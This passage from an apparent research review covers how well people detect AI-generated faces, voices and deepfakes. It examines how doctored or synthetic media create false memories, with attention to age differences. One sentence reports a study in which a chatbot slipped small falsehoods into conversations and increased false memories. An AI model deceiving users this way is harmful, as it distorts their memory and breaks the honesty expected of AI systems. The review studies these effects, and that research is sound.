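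"Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, have done better than other people at spotting AI-generated faces, which seems at first to contradict the finding that face recognition adds nothing. In Gray, Davis and colleagues' *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), 283 super-recognisers outperformed 381 ordinary participants on faces from generative adversarial networks, the family that includes StyleGAN. Another test used faces from the most advanced systems, according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), after the researchers had removed any with obvious flaws. In that test, 36 super-recognisers averaged 57.3% and 89 other people 50.7%, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*, and some of the ordinary participants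 beat the super-recognisers.

These findings are compatible with Chow's if super-recognisers also tend to be good at recognising objects in general, as the correlation between the two abilities suggests. But even super-recognisers, who are rare, had an advantage of less than seven percentage points on the harder faces.

### Analytic thinking and political interest

Appel and Prietzel expected reflective people to catch more political deepfakes. They measured reflection with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

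In the first study, with 199 viewers of the Johnson video, each extra puzzle solved multiplied the odds of suspecting a fake by 1.23, and each extra point on a five-point scale of political interest multiplied them by 1.49. For a viewer with the average 41% chance of suspecting a fake, one more puzzle solved corresponds to a chance of about 46%, and one more point of political interest to about 51%.

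The second study mostly did not replicate this. Its 233 participants watched the Johnson clip and a 2018 deepfake of Barack Obama. Reflective people were slightly more likely to call the Johnson video manipulated (0.13 points on the seven-point scale for each puzzle solved), but no more likely to call the Obama video manipulated. Political interest made no difference for either video. Neither study included a genuine clip, so a viewer who distrusted all political videos would have scored as well as one who could tell genuine videos from fake ones.

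When reflection did help, it helped people notice that the content was implausible. Reflective participants were more likely to say that the politician's words had made them suspicious, but no more likely to mention bad lip movements or other technical faults. In a third study, with 445 people, reflective participants were also more doubtful of a false news article about the Johnson video, whether or not the video accompanied it. Analytic thinking may protect people from far-fetched claims in any medium, but it would presumably help less with a fabricated clip of a politician saying something ordinary.

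### Knowing the person or the language

People probably find it harder to accept a fake of someone they know well, and the Leiden study supports this. Participants' odds of classifying a clip correctly were 2.24 times as high when they knew the celebrity, which would raise a 75% chance of being right to about 87%. Greater trust in familiar faces cannot explain the gain, because most of the clips were fake and trust would have lowered the scores.

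With newer images, by contrast, Kramer and colleagues found that as familiarity with a celebrity's face rose from the lowest level to the highest, accuracy on genuine photographs rose from 59% to 79%, but accuracy on fakes fell from 34% to 29%. People who knew the face were a little better at telling genuine photographs from fakes (sensitivity, d′, rose from about −0.18 to 0.25), but they were also readier to accept any picture that looked like that person (response bias, c, rose from 0.32 to 0.68), so they missed slightly more fakes.

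The contrast may have to do with how the fakes were made. A face swap from 2020 often looks subtly unlike the person, and a fan may notice the wrong expression in a clip. Kramer's images were modelled on real photographs, and such images can match what the fan remembers. When the researchers placed two genuine photographs next to each test image, accuracy on fakes rose from 32% to 56%, a much larger gain than familiarity gave.

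It is less clear whether familiarity protects against cloned voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used only voices the listeners did not know. The researchers suggest that a clone of a partner or close friend might be less convincing, because people remember in detail how such a person sounds.

Understanding the language helps only slightly. In the coin-toss study, people correctly classified 54.5% of clips in a language they spoke fluently and 51.3% of clips in a foreign one. The advantage was largest for video with sound (56.5% against 52%), but even there it was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference may still matter to people who get news or business calls in a second language, since they may miss an odd intonation that a native speaker would hear.

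### Social media use, conspiracy mentality and self-rated knowledge

Nas and de Kleijn found that people who see conspiracies behind events were slightly better at spotting deepfakes. They had expected the opposite, since earlier research had linked such beliefs to accepting false news. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in detection. People who spent more hours on social media also did better, with a correlation of 0.29, or about 8%, but posting often or having many contacts made no clear difference.

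The researchers suggest that people with a conspiracy mentality are more suspicious and so watch more carefully. Suspicion alone would not have been enough to score well, because the score also penalised people for rejecting genuine clips. The result may not extend much further, because the participants knew they were looking for fakes, and the clips had no sound and made no claims. Someone inclined to believe in secret plots could do well on such clips but readily believe a fabricated recording of ministers discussing one. The social media finding does not show that scrolling teaches people to detect fakes, since young people who are quick to notice visual detail might simply enjoy spending time online.

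People who considered themselves well informed about synthetic media were hardly any better at spotting it. In the coin-toss study, those who called themselves highly familiar with it scored 51.9%, compared with 51% for the somewhat familiar and 51.1% for the unfamiliar. Experience with AI was also a poor predictor in Chow's studies. Self-ratings are a crude measure of knowledge, so specific, tested knowledge may still help.

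### Does skill with faces carry over to voices?

Ivory and colleagues tested whether people have a general skill at spotting fakes, which would let a short test identify those most at risk. They gave 172 people aged 18 to 30 a face task and a voice task, each with 20 real and 20 synthetic items. Face scores accounted for only 2% of the variation in voice scores, and the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.053). The researchers concluded that detection ability may be specific to each medium.

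Their data cannot rule out a moderate link. With only 40 voices per person, chance alone would give the d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the observed value was 0.45. Most of the apparent differences in voice skill were therefore probably noise, which would hide much of any real link with skill at judging faces. A longer test, or voices that were easier to tell apart, would test the link better.

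The result is still evidence against using a single "vulnerability" score in practice. A bank that tested its staff on generated portraits would learn little about which of them might obey a cloned voice on the phone. Skill may not transfer well even within one medium. Appel and Prietzel's participants rated both the Johnson and the Obama deepfake, and the two ratings correlated at only 0.17, though ratings of single clips are noisy.

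### Confidence

People's confidence carried over from faces to voices much more than their skill did. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, average confidence on one task accounted for 66% of the variation in confidence on the other. Participants were also slightly more confident about voices, although they did much worse on them.

Participants had some idea of when they were right about faces, but not about voices. The researchers calculated how well each person's confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for voices. Listeners therefore have little reason to rely on feeling sure that a caller is genuine.

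Other evidence is mixed or discouraging. Sulimani and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence once, after they had classified all the faces, and found no significant link between that rating and accuracy. *Can You Trust What You See?* reports a large gap between how well social media users thought they could recognise AI content and how well they actually did. Neither finding rules out that people can tell an easy face from a hard one, but they seem to lack a sense of how good they are overall.

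### Is detection related to source memory?

Prediction 1 was that weak source memory should matter little while a person watches a new clip. None of the studies above tested this directly, because none gave the same people both a source memory test and a detection test.

In the closest study, by Sulimani and colleagues, 54 people aged 21 to 50 rated 32 faces for attractiveness, without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then saw each face next to a new one and picked the one they had seen before. After that, they classified the original 32 faces as human or AI-generated. How well people remembered the faces was almost unrelated to how well they classified them (r = −0.075). With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.20, so a strong positive link is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

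The experiment is a limited test of the prediction because it measured item memory, which required participants to remember only whether they had seen a face, not where. Participants also classified faces they had already seen twice, whereas the prediction concerns material new to the viewer.

Chow's research points in a similar direction. The ability that predicted detection in those studies is one that both memory tests and purely perceptual tests draw on. Skill at recognising faces, which the researchers measured partly with a face memory test, contributed nothing further in the main analysis. We would expect this result under prediction 1 if judging a new face depends mainly on seeing it well. Prediction 1 is therefore plausible on this evidence, but still untested.

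A correlation between source memory and detection in a future study would not necessarily overturn the prediction. The reflective viewers who doubted the Johnson video did so because it made no sense for him to endorse Corbyn. In source monitoring theory, people make the same kind of check when they realise that a vivid memory cannot be right. People who habitually make such checks might do better on both tests, even if remembering sources doesn't help them spot a fake. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure analytic thinking as well, and include plausible fakes that such a check would not expose.

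## Can synthetic media create false memories?

Synthetic images and videos can lead people to report events that never happened. It is less clear that they do this more effectively than a few misleading sentences. Some of the reports are also guesses or beliefs rather than memories. Most experiments on AI-made media tested people within minutes, although source monitoring theory predicts more errors later.

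### Doctored childhood photographs

Researchers studied this question before generative AI existed. In *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) showed 20 adults photographs from their childhoods and asked what they remembered of each event. One photograph was a fake that placed the participant, as a child, in a hot-air balloon. The researchers interviewed each person three times and had them practise picturing the ride. By the end, half had described at least some details of a balloon trip they never took. Miriam Johnson, Svein Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Scandinavia for *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event.

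The photograph was probably not the only cause, because repeated interviews can produce such reports too. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, a review of attempts to implant childhood memories, describes an experiment in which Hyman and colleagues asked 51 students about invented accidents, such as spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. Nobody recalled the accident at the first interview, but 17.6% did at the second and 25.4% at the third.

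A written description may be even more likely than a fake picture to create a false memory. Garry and Wade (2005), in *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words*, gave some people a doctored photograph of a balloon ride and others a short written account of the ride. About 80% of the readers formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw the photograph. Murphy and colleagues suggest that this is because a photograph fixes how the scene looked, which leaves people less to imagine, and people may later mistake what they imagined for a memory.

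A genuine photograph can also make a false story more convincing. An article in The Psychologist describes an experiment in which people heard about an invented school event involving slime. Of those who heard only the description, 23% formed false memories, compared with 65% of those who also received a real photograph of their class from that year. The photograph gave people real faces to use in picturing the event, although it did not show the event itself.

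### When does a wrong answer count as a false memory?

A participant who says she remembers an invented event may be able to picture it. But she may also be guessing, relying on a vague sense of having heard about it, trusting the researcher, or trying to be helpful.

Wade and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers should report false beliefs and false memories separately. They cite a study in which people rated their false memories, but not their false beliefs, as similar in quality to real memories. Different factors may also influence the two. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, describes a study in which highly plausible events were more likely to produce false beliefs, but only when people were led to think the event had happened once. A plausible deepfake might therefore change what viewers believe happened without giving them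 any memory of it.

Pressure from the researcher can also raise the number of false memories reported. In the punch bowl experiment, the interviewers stressed that they expected full details, so some students may have supplied them out of politeness.

Researchers still disagree about how to score the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell falsely told adults that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) reexamines the data from a replication and concludes that researchers had overstated the danger.

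### Does a deepfake work better than text?

Murphy and Flynn (2022), in *Deepfake false memories*, ran two experiments with 682 people in total. Participants saw fake news stories as text alone, with a photograph, or with a deepfake video, and said whether they remembered the events. Participants rated the deepfakes as convincing, and some reported false memories after watching one, but the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than the other two formats.

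The experiment on invented film remakes had a similar result. Murphy and colleagues told each of 436 people about four real remakes and two invented ones, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Three of the six descriptions came with a clip, which was a deepfake if the film was invented. On average, 49% of participants "remembered" an invented remake. The simple average across all four invented films was 49% for people who saw the deepfake and 49.5% for people who only read the description.

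Every participant read the description, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a deepfake to text. The deepfake had no detectable additional effect. The news experiments had the same design, so neither study tested the effect of a deepfake without text.

The 49% is probably too high as an estimate of false memory. The researchers counted people who had only "heard of" a film and left out those who were unsure, both of which raise the percentage. An invented 2020 remake of *Captain Marvel* also raised the average, with 73% remembering it, compared with 40% to 43% for the other three invented films. Many people may have been thinking of the real *Captain Marvel*, which came out in 2019. Some real films were remembered little more often than the invented ones. Only 43% of those who read about the real remake of *Total Recall* remembered it, and 49% of those who also saw a clip. At least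 some of the answers therefore probably reflect a vague sense of familiarity.

The researchers then revealed that some of the films might be made up, and asked how likely each was to be real. On a scale from 0 to 100, the invented films averaged about 30 and the real ones 66. Some participants may have given up a memory once they had reason to check it, while others may never have been confident in it. These averages include people who had not claimed to remember the films, so we can't tell from them how many participants changed their minds.

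Some older evidence does suggest that video is especially influential. Murphy and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which some people watched a doctored video of another participant cheating at a gambling task. They were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had witnessed the cheating as people who were only told that the video existed. A signature does not prove a false memory, because someone could sign without remembering any cheating if they trusted the video. Video may be better at convincing people that an event happened than at making them remember it. In a criminal investigation, a false witness statement could do just as much harm whether or not the witness had a false memory.

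There is too little research to settle the question. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in April 2024 for experiments and surveys on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memory and behaviour. They found 22 papers, only six of which compared deepfakes with another format. Two of those six found deepfakes more credible than text, and two did not. The other two, the studies of news stories and film remakes, were also the only ones on memory. Gillian Murphy co-wrote both and the review, so a replication by another group would be especially useful.

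### Altered versions of pictures people have already seen

Other experiments change details of a real scene instead of inventing an event. Nightingale and Wade (2022), in *Identifying and minimising the impact of fake visual media*, describe one in which researchers added riot police and aggressive-looking demonstrators to a photograph of a peaceful 2003 protest in Rome. People who saw the doctored version were more likely to say the protest had involved injuries and property damage, and were less inclined to join future protests.

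Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested AI edits on 200 people in four groups of 50. Participants looked through 24 ordinary photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second version of the set. For some groups, this version included edits to 12 of the pictures, such as adding a military vehicle to a street, removing melting ice or changing a woman's expression. Two groups saw the second set as five-second AI-generated videos, and all four saw a label describing it as AI-enhanced.

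Participants then answered a question about each original picture, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a false memory and recorded "unsure" answers separately. The table shows average results for the 12 pictures that some groups saw in edited form.

| Second set | False memories (out of 12) | Correct answers (out of 12) | Confidence in false memories |
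|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of unedited images | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| AI-edited images | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of AI-edited images | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

There is strong evidence that editing caused errors. People who saw edited images made significantly more errors than those who saw the originals again, but the groups did about equally well on the 12 pictures that nobody had edited. Changes to people's appearance produced the most errors: 45% of answers were wrong in the edited-video group, compared with 19% for unedited images. Changes to the surroundings had the largest relative effect, raising the error rate from 10% to 33%. Younger participants made slightly more errors than older ones.

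There is less evidence that movement adds to the effect. Turning edited images into videos raised the average number of false memories from 3.77 to 4.64, and turning unedited images into videos raised it from 2.27 to 2.84, but the researchers list neither difference as significant. They do report that the videos made from edited images significantly reduced the number of correct answers.

The scoring also doesn't show how many of the errors were false memories. Even people who saw the same unedited pictures twice got more than two answers in twelve wrong, and edits could add errors without altering any memory. Suppose a viewer has forgotten four of the twelve details. If she hasn't seen edited versions, she guesses and gets about two wrong. If she has just seen them, she may assume the originals looked the same and get all four wrong. Her errors would then double, much as they did in the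 experiment.

Neither the "unsure" option nor high confidence rules this out, because a person who infers the answer from the edited picture may feel sure of it. Researchers could learn more by asking participants which version of the picture contained the detail, and whether they remembered seeing it there or had worked it out.

### Why these results do not contradict each other

Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared misleading pictures with no misleading information, whereas Murphy's group compared different ways of presenting the same false story. If another group in Pataranutaporn's experiment had read that there was a military vehicle in the street, they might have made as many errors as those who saw one in a picture. Text can distort memory for details. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment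 in which a chatbot slipped small falsehoods into a conversation, causing people to form more false memories.

The memory tasks also differed. In the picture experiment, participants had to keep two real experiences apart, and the pictures were nearly identical except for the edited detail. Source monitoring theory predicts confusion in that situation. The question was also visual, so a picture of the wrong answer was directly relevant.

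An invented film has no original version that a participant could confuse it with. She has to decide whether the film exists, and might reason that she would surely have heard about Will Smith playing Neo. A one-sentence description is enough to raise that question, and a clip may not make it easier to answer.

If this explanation is right, small edits to real footage could distort memory more than complete inventions do. Someone who watched the mayor's press conference might later remember an envelope that appeared only in an edited copy, but reject a fabricated confession because nothing else they know supports it. Testing this would require an experiment that compares the two kinds of fake directly and includes text versions of both.

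### Do source errors grow with delay?

Prediction 2 was that, over time, people would forget where a clip came from but still remember what it showed. None of the 22 papers in the review by Ching and colleagues included a later follow-up, and the picture experiment tested people within minutes. Ching and colleagues consider the lack of follow-ups one of the largest gaps in the field. They cite the "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget why they discounted it. A deepfake that seems harmless in an immediate test could become more persuasive later in the same way.

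The closest experiment with a delay concerns text that people wrote themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to propose solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each solution. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether the idea and the sentence had each been their own or had come with AI help. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

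| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants had the most trouble identifying sources when either the idea or the sentence, but not both, came from AI. When they had done everything alone, their odds of correctly identifying the source of an idea (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 12 to 1. Those odds were 95% lower, about 0.6 to 1, when the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the participant had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence. The odds of correctly identifying the source of the sentence were 65% lower than for work done alone when only the idea came from AI, and 63% lower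 when only the sentence did.

The 37.7% accuracy is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually claimed the idea as theirs. Participants also overestimated the accuracy of their memory, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences in relative terms.

Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that participants recognised 86% of the solutions they had worked on. When participants recognised a solution, they remembered the source of the idea only 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time, and guessed otherwise.

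This matches prediction 2, that after a week people will remember the content well but the source poorly. But the researchers did not test people on the first day, so the experiment cannot show that the gap grew. Nobody was trying to deceive the participants either, and confusing one's own idea with a chatbot's is different from confusing a deepfake with the news. In both situations, though, the person knew the source at the time.

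People may also forget whether a clip was real well before a week has passed. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 clips, half of them fake, and were told after each answer whether the clip was real. They then judged the same clips again in a new order. Anyone who remembered all the answers would have scored 100%, but average accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0%. Participants called 49% of the fakes real in the first round and 39% in the second. Of the judgements that were right in the first round, 18% were wrong in the second.

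A rough calculation suggests how little of the feedback people used. Suppose they remembered a share *m* of the answers and judged the other clips as well as before. Then

0.680 = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.633

which gives *m* ≈ 0.13, or about one answer in eight. With a second set of clips, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.2%, *m* is about 0.21. These figures are only illustrative, because some people may have ignored the feedback, and Hashmi and colleagues did not measure memory directly. But they suggest that people may fail to connect a clip with its label in the first place, in which case there is little left to fade.

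In another experiment, described by Nightingale and Wade, people filled a basket with 12 food items from their preferred brands and posed for a photograph with it. About a week later, they saw a doctored copy in which four of the items had changed brand. In a surprise test the next day, they often remembered choosing brands that appeared only in the doctored picture, and many came to like those brands more. The researchers made the fake photographs without today's generators, but the result shows that an altered picture can affect people's memory of their own choices a day after they see it.

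### Videos of oneself

Most deepfake research concerns other people or public events, but anyone can now generate a clip of themselves. For a magazine article about Sora, a video app that OpenAI has since closed, Requarth (2026) interviewed a user, Andrew Deutsch. He had made a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting ready to walk his dog, he felt for a moment as if he had really climbed it. "It felt like a memory, very faintly," he said. Another user was most unsettled by videos set in an approximate copy of her living room.

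Loftus told Requarth that plausibility would matter. Someone who sees a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison will know they have never been there, whereas an ordinary scene at home is harder to rule out. The balloon experiments show that people can still form false memories of an unusual event, at least when an interviewer encourages them to imagine it. Deutsch had no interviewer, but he had watched the clip repeatedly, and he knew he had made it himself.

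Such anecdotes cannot show how common the experience is, or whether it ever becomes a firm belief. Older experiments with doctored videos suggest it might become one. Murphy and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw a fake video of themselves cheating were more likely to come to believe they had cheated. But those participants were in a laboratory and had been accused, which may have made them more willing to accept the evidence.

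Experiments on false memory have not yet tested the latest video generators. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) reports a study of 100 people that used realistic AI videos, but it measured how watching them affected confidence in authentic videos, not what people later remembered. An experiment on clips that participants make themselves would need to include ordinary scenes as well as spectacular ones, and a comparison group who only read about or imagined the scenes.

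## How does vulnerability change with age?

Older adults have more false memories than younger adults, on average, and most studies also find them somewhat worse at spotting synthetic media. There is far more evidence on memory, but it comes mainly from experiments with word lists, slides and films, so its relevance to deepfakes is an inference. There is very little research on children and synthetic media.

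### Why older adults lose the source before the content

Meini and Rosola (2025), in *Vulnerability to Disinformation in Older Age*, point out that many older people still learn and retain new information but cannot recall where, when or how they learned it. Source monitoring depends on the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, and the prefrontal cortex. Both regions tend to be less active in older adults during memory tasks. Older adults may therefore be worse both at linking a label to a clip in memory and at checking that memory later.

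Fuzzy-trace theory predicts something similar, because memory for gist holds up well with age while memory for surface detail declines. A week after watching the mayor's fabricated confession, a 75-year-old may remember the bribe as well as a 25-year-old does, but be less likely to remember the label saying that AI made the video.

Meini and Rosola argue that this matters most for false stories that sound plausible. Conspiracy theories, by contrast, often follow a familiar plot, which an older person can recognise and reject without remembering the source.

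In a study cited by Nas and de Kleijn, Facebook users over 65 shared almost seven times as many articles from fake news websites as users aged 18 to 29. Forgetting sources probably does not fully explain this difference, because people usually share an article soon after reading it, when they have had little time to forget the source. Trust in friends, political motives and inexperience with the internet could all contribute.

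Older adults may also be more confident in their source errors. Dodson and Krueger (2006), in *I misremember it well*, showed people a video and then gave them a questionnaire that mentioned events not in the video. Younger and older adults who remembered the real events equally well were about equally likely to claim they had seen the suggested ones. Younger adults mostly made this mistake when they were unsure, but older adults were most likely to make it when they felt most confident. An older person's certainty that they saw something on the evening news may therefore be weak evidence that they did.

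### How large is the difference?

*A meta-analysis of false memory in healthy and pathological cognitive aging* (Huan, Otgaar and colleagues, 2026) combined 414 results from 150 articles. It distinguished spontaneous false memories, such as remembering "needle" from a list of related words that didn't include it, from those induced by misleading information. A deepfake that misleads someone about a real event would produce the second kind.

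Older adults had more spontaneous and suggestion-induced false memories than younger adults. The gap was g = 0.538 for spontaneous false memories (95% interval 0.432 to 0.644) and g = 0.460 for suggestion-induced ones (0.255 to 0.665), and the two gaps did not differ significantly. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.46 means that a randomly chosen older adult will have more false memories than a randomly chosen younger adult about 63% of the time, so many older people do better than many younger ones.

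The researchers found signs of publication bias, where studies with striking results are more likely to be published, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. Older adults were also more likely to say they recognised new items unrelated to what they had studied (g = 0.257), so part of the gap may reflect a general tendency to answer "yes".

For suggestion-induced false memories, the gap depended on how people had experienced the original event and on how researchers tested them.

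| Condition | Age gap (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original event had pictures and sound | 0.651 | 0.394 to 0.908 |
| Original event had pictures only | 0.154 | −0.132 to 0.441 |
| Recognition test | 0.602 | 0.345 to 0.859 |
| Recall test | 0.212 | −0.082 to 0.506 |

A recognition test resembles a leading question, such as "Did you see the mayor take an envelope?", while a recall test resembles an open one, such as "What did the mayor do?" The results suggest that relatives or police officers who want an accurate account from an older person should ask the open question first. But these comparisons are between separate studies, which also differed in other ways.

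The age gap was about the same, with no detectable difference, whether people encountered the false detail in a written account, a question or a photograph. These results give no sign that fake pictures are especially effective on older people, although deepfake video was not one of the categories compared.

The age gap in spontaneous false memories was larger for pictures than for words. Huan and colleagues explain that pictures give people distinctive details, which help them reject things they never saw, and that younger adults make better use of these details. The gap was also larger when the test came more than a day after learning than when it came within an hour, because false memories became less common over the longer delay in younger adults but not in older ones. Delay made no clear difference to the age gap in suggestion-induced false memories.

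Education may protect some older people. The age gap in suggestion-induced false memories was smaller in studies whose older participants had more years of education. Schooling could teach people better ways of remembering, but more educated people also tend to be healthier and wealthier, and the analysis cannot separate these explanations.

### An experiment in which younger people made more errors

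In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment on AI-edited pictures, by contrast, older participants had fewer false memories. Each extra year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer (95% interval 0.008 to 0.055 fewer), or about one fewer in 12 for a 30-year age difference.

The researchers call the effect small, but between the ages of 25 and 65 it would add up to about 1.2 false memories, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. That is at least as large as the gap in the meta-analysis, but in the opposite direction.

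The experiment included too few old people to support such a projection. Participants ranged from 20 to 73 but averaged 38, with a standard deviation of about 12 years. If their ages followed a bell curve, only about three of the 200 were over 65. The result is mainly a comparison of people in their twenties with people in middle age. The older participants had also signed up for paid online studies, so they may have been more comfortable with computers and more practised at memory tests than most people their age.

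Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that younger people may trust AI-filtered pictures more because they see so many of them, or may pay attention to pictures differently. Another possibility is that younger participants remembered the edited pictures better. Someone who clearly remembers a military vehicle from the second set, but forgets that there were two sets, will give a wrong answer about the first, a mistake that someone who barely noticed the vehicle can't make. But younger people should then have remembered the original pictures better too, which would have protected them from this mistake.

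The analysis also does not show that edits affected younger people more. It reports the overall relationship between age and errors, but does not test whether that relationship was stronger in the groups that saw edited pictures. Younger participants may simply have answered more hastily or chosen "unsure" less often. Age was also one of eight traits and categories in the model. If none of them had a real effect, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one would produce a result this strong.

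The conflict with the meta-analysis is smaller than it first appears, because the pictures had no sound, and the age gap in suggestion-induced false memories was small and uncertain for events without sound. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that young adults are safe from edited pictures, but it provides little evidence about people over 65.

### Do older adults forget warnings first?

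Prediction 3 was that people who are poor at linking content to its source will forget labels and warnings first, and older adults were the obvious candidates. *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults* (Alberts and Castel, 2025) came close to testing this with 96 students (average age 20) and 96 older adults (average age 69). Participants saw 24 faces, some real and some artificial, each labeled as someone who had or had not committed a scam. They knew that a memory test would follow. In the test, they saw the faces again and chose the label that had appeared with each.

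| Group | Right about real faces | Right about artificial faces |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 72% | 64% |
| Older adults | 68% | 62% |

Younger and older adults did not differ significantly overall, although the researchers had expected younger adults to do better, as in their earlier experiment with real faces alone. Younger adults remembered the labels of real faces better than the labels of artificial faces. The difference was nearly as large in older adults, but it was not significant.

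Both groups remembered few of the labels. Guessing would give 50%, so an average of 68% implies that younger adults remembered about 36% of the labels and guessed the rest. For older adults the figure is about 30%. If most people forget a warning within minutes, an age difference would be hard to see. The study may also have been too small to detect a gap of a few percentage points.

Older and younger adults differed more in whom they trusted. On a scale from 0 to 10, younger adults rated the trustworthiness of real faces at 4.97 on average and artificial faces at 3.83. Older adults rated them at 5.39 and 5.14, a difference that could be due to chance. Alberts and Castel made the artificial faces from photographs with FaceGen, a face-modelling program, and they look less lifelike than modern AI portraits. Younger adults may have distrusted them because they looked artificial, and might trust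 more realistic ones as much as real faces.

Learning that someone was a scammer lowered trust in both age groups. Across all participants, trust ratings fell by 0.69 points for faces labeled as scammers, compared with 0.28 points for unlabeled faces. Older adults can evidently use a warning while they remember it. Some warnings later backfire in older people because a face or claim still feels familiar after they have forgotten the warning.

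Prediction 3 is plausible for old age but unconfirmed for synthetic media. General memory research supports it well, but the closest test found no clear age difference. That test was incomplete because it did not measure whether participants recognised the faces themselves, and its labels described a person's conduct rather than how a picture was made.

Prediction 2, that source errors grow with delay because people forget the source before the content, has weaker support in older adults. The age gap in spontaneous false memories grows with delay, but the gap in false memories induced by suggestion, which are closer to the deepfake case, apparently does not. Source errors could still grow with delay at a similar rate in both age groups. Researchers could test this directly by showing labelled deepfakes to younger and older adults, then testing their memory for the clips and labels on the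 same day and again some weeks later.

### Mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease

People with mild cognitive impairment have more trouble with memory or thinking than is usual for their age, but can mostly manage daily life. Huan and colleagues pooled studies of this condition and of Alzheimer's disease to compare patients with healthy older adults.

Patients had more spontaneous false memories than healthy older people (g = 0.486, 95% interval 0.053 to 0.919), but the result depends on one unusual study. Without it, the difference shrinks to 0.333 and the interval just includes zero (−0.003 to 0.668). The estimate for suggestion-induced false memories was larger (0.608), but it came from only eight studies and its interval runs from −0.286 to 1.502, so patients could be much more suggestible than healthy older people or slightly less. The lack of a significant difference is little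 reassurance, because eight studies with such varied results could easily miss a large one.

Patients remembered the items they had studied far less well than healthy older adults did (g = −1.181). This may explain why their false memories did not increase more. To remember "needle" falsely, a person has to retain the theme of the list, and some patients lose the theme as well. In some studies, patients accepted fewer false items than healthy people did.

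The same might happen with a deepfake. Someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease may forget the mayor's confession, and so never misattribute it to the news. But forgetting doesn't protect them from a caller with a cloned voice who asks for money straight away. A person with mild impairment may be worse off, since they can often still answer the phone, use a bank account and remember the gist of a false story. The meta-analysis may have hidden this difference by combining the two conditions.

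### Are older adults worse at spotting synthetic media?

The largest study of age and AI portraits, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), found that accuracy declined with age. It tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 online between August 2025 and January 2026. Each participant classified ten real photographs and ten portraits made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 as real or AI-generated. Average accuracy was 85.2%. It fell by 0.607 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and by 0.230 points among people using computers. If the decline is steady, a 65-year-old would score about 24 points lower than a 25-year-old on a phone and 9 points lower on a computer.

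On phones, older people missed more fakes and also rejected more genuine photographs, to almost the same extent. Accuracy fell by 0.756 points per year of age on ChatGPT portraits and by 0.479 on Imagen portraits, an average of 0.618. Half the items were photographs, so accuracy on photographs must have fallen by about 0.596 points per year to produce the overall decline of 0.607. In signal detection terms, older people had lower sensitivity but about the same response bias, so greater trust cannot explain the decline.

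Other studies of still images had similar results. *How Age Affects the Detection of Personalized AI-Generated Images* tested 112 people with synthetic pictures of one person. Younger participants were more accurate and more confident, and older ones took longer to decide. In the brain-scanning study by Washburn and colleagues, adults aged 60 to 89 had a stronger tendency than those aged 18 to 37 to rate generated faces as more real than photographs. A general tendency to trust would not explain this difference, because it would have raised older adults' ratings of the photographs just as much.

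The coin-toss study by Cooke and colleagues also found that older participants were less accurate, with the steepest decline for audio clips and videos with sound. Age accounted for only about 4% of the differences in accuracy between people, but scores were close to chance at most ages, so they had little room to fall.

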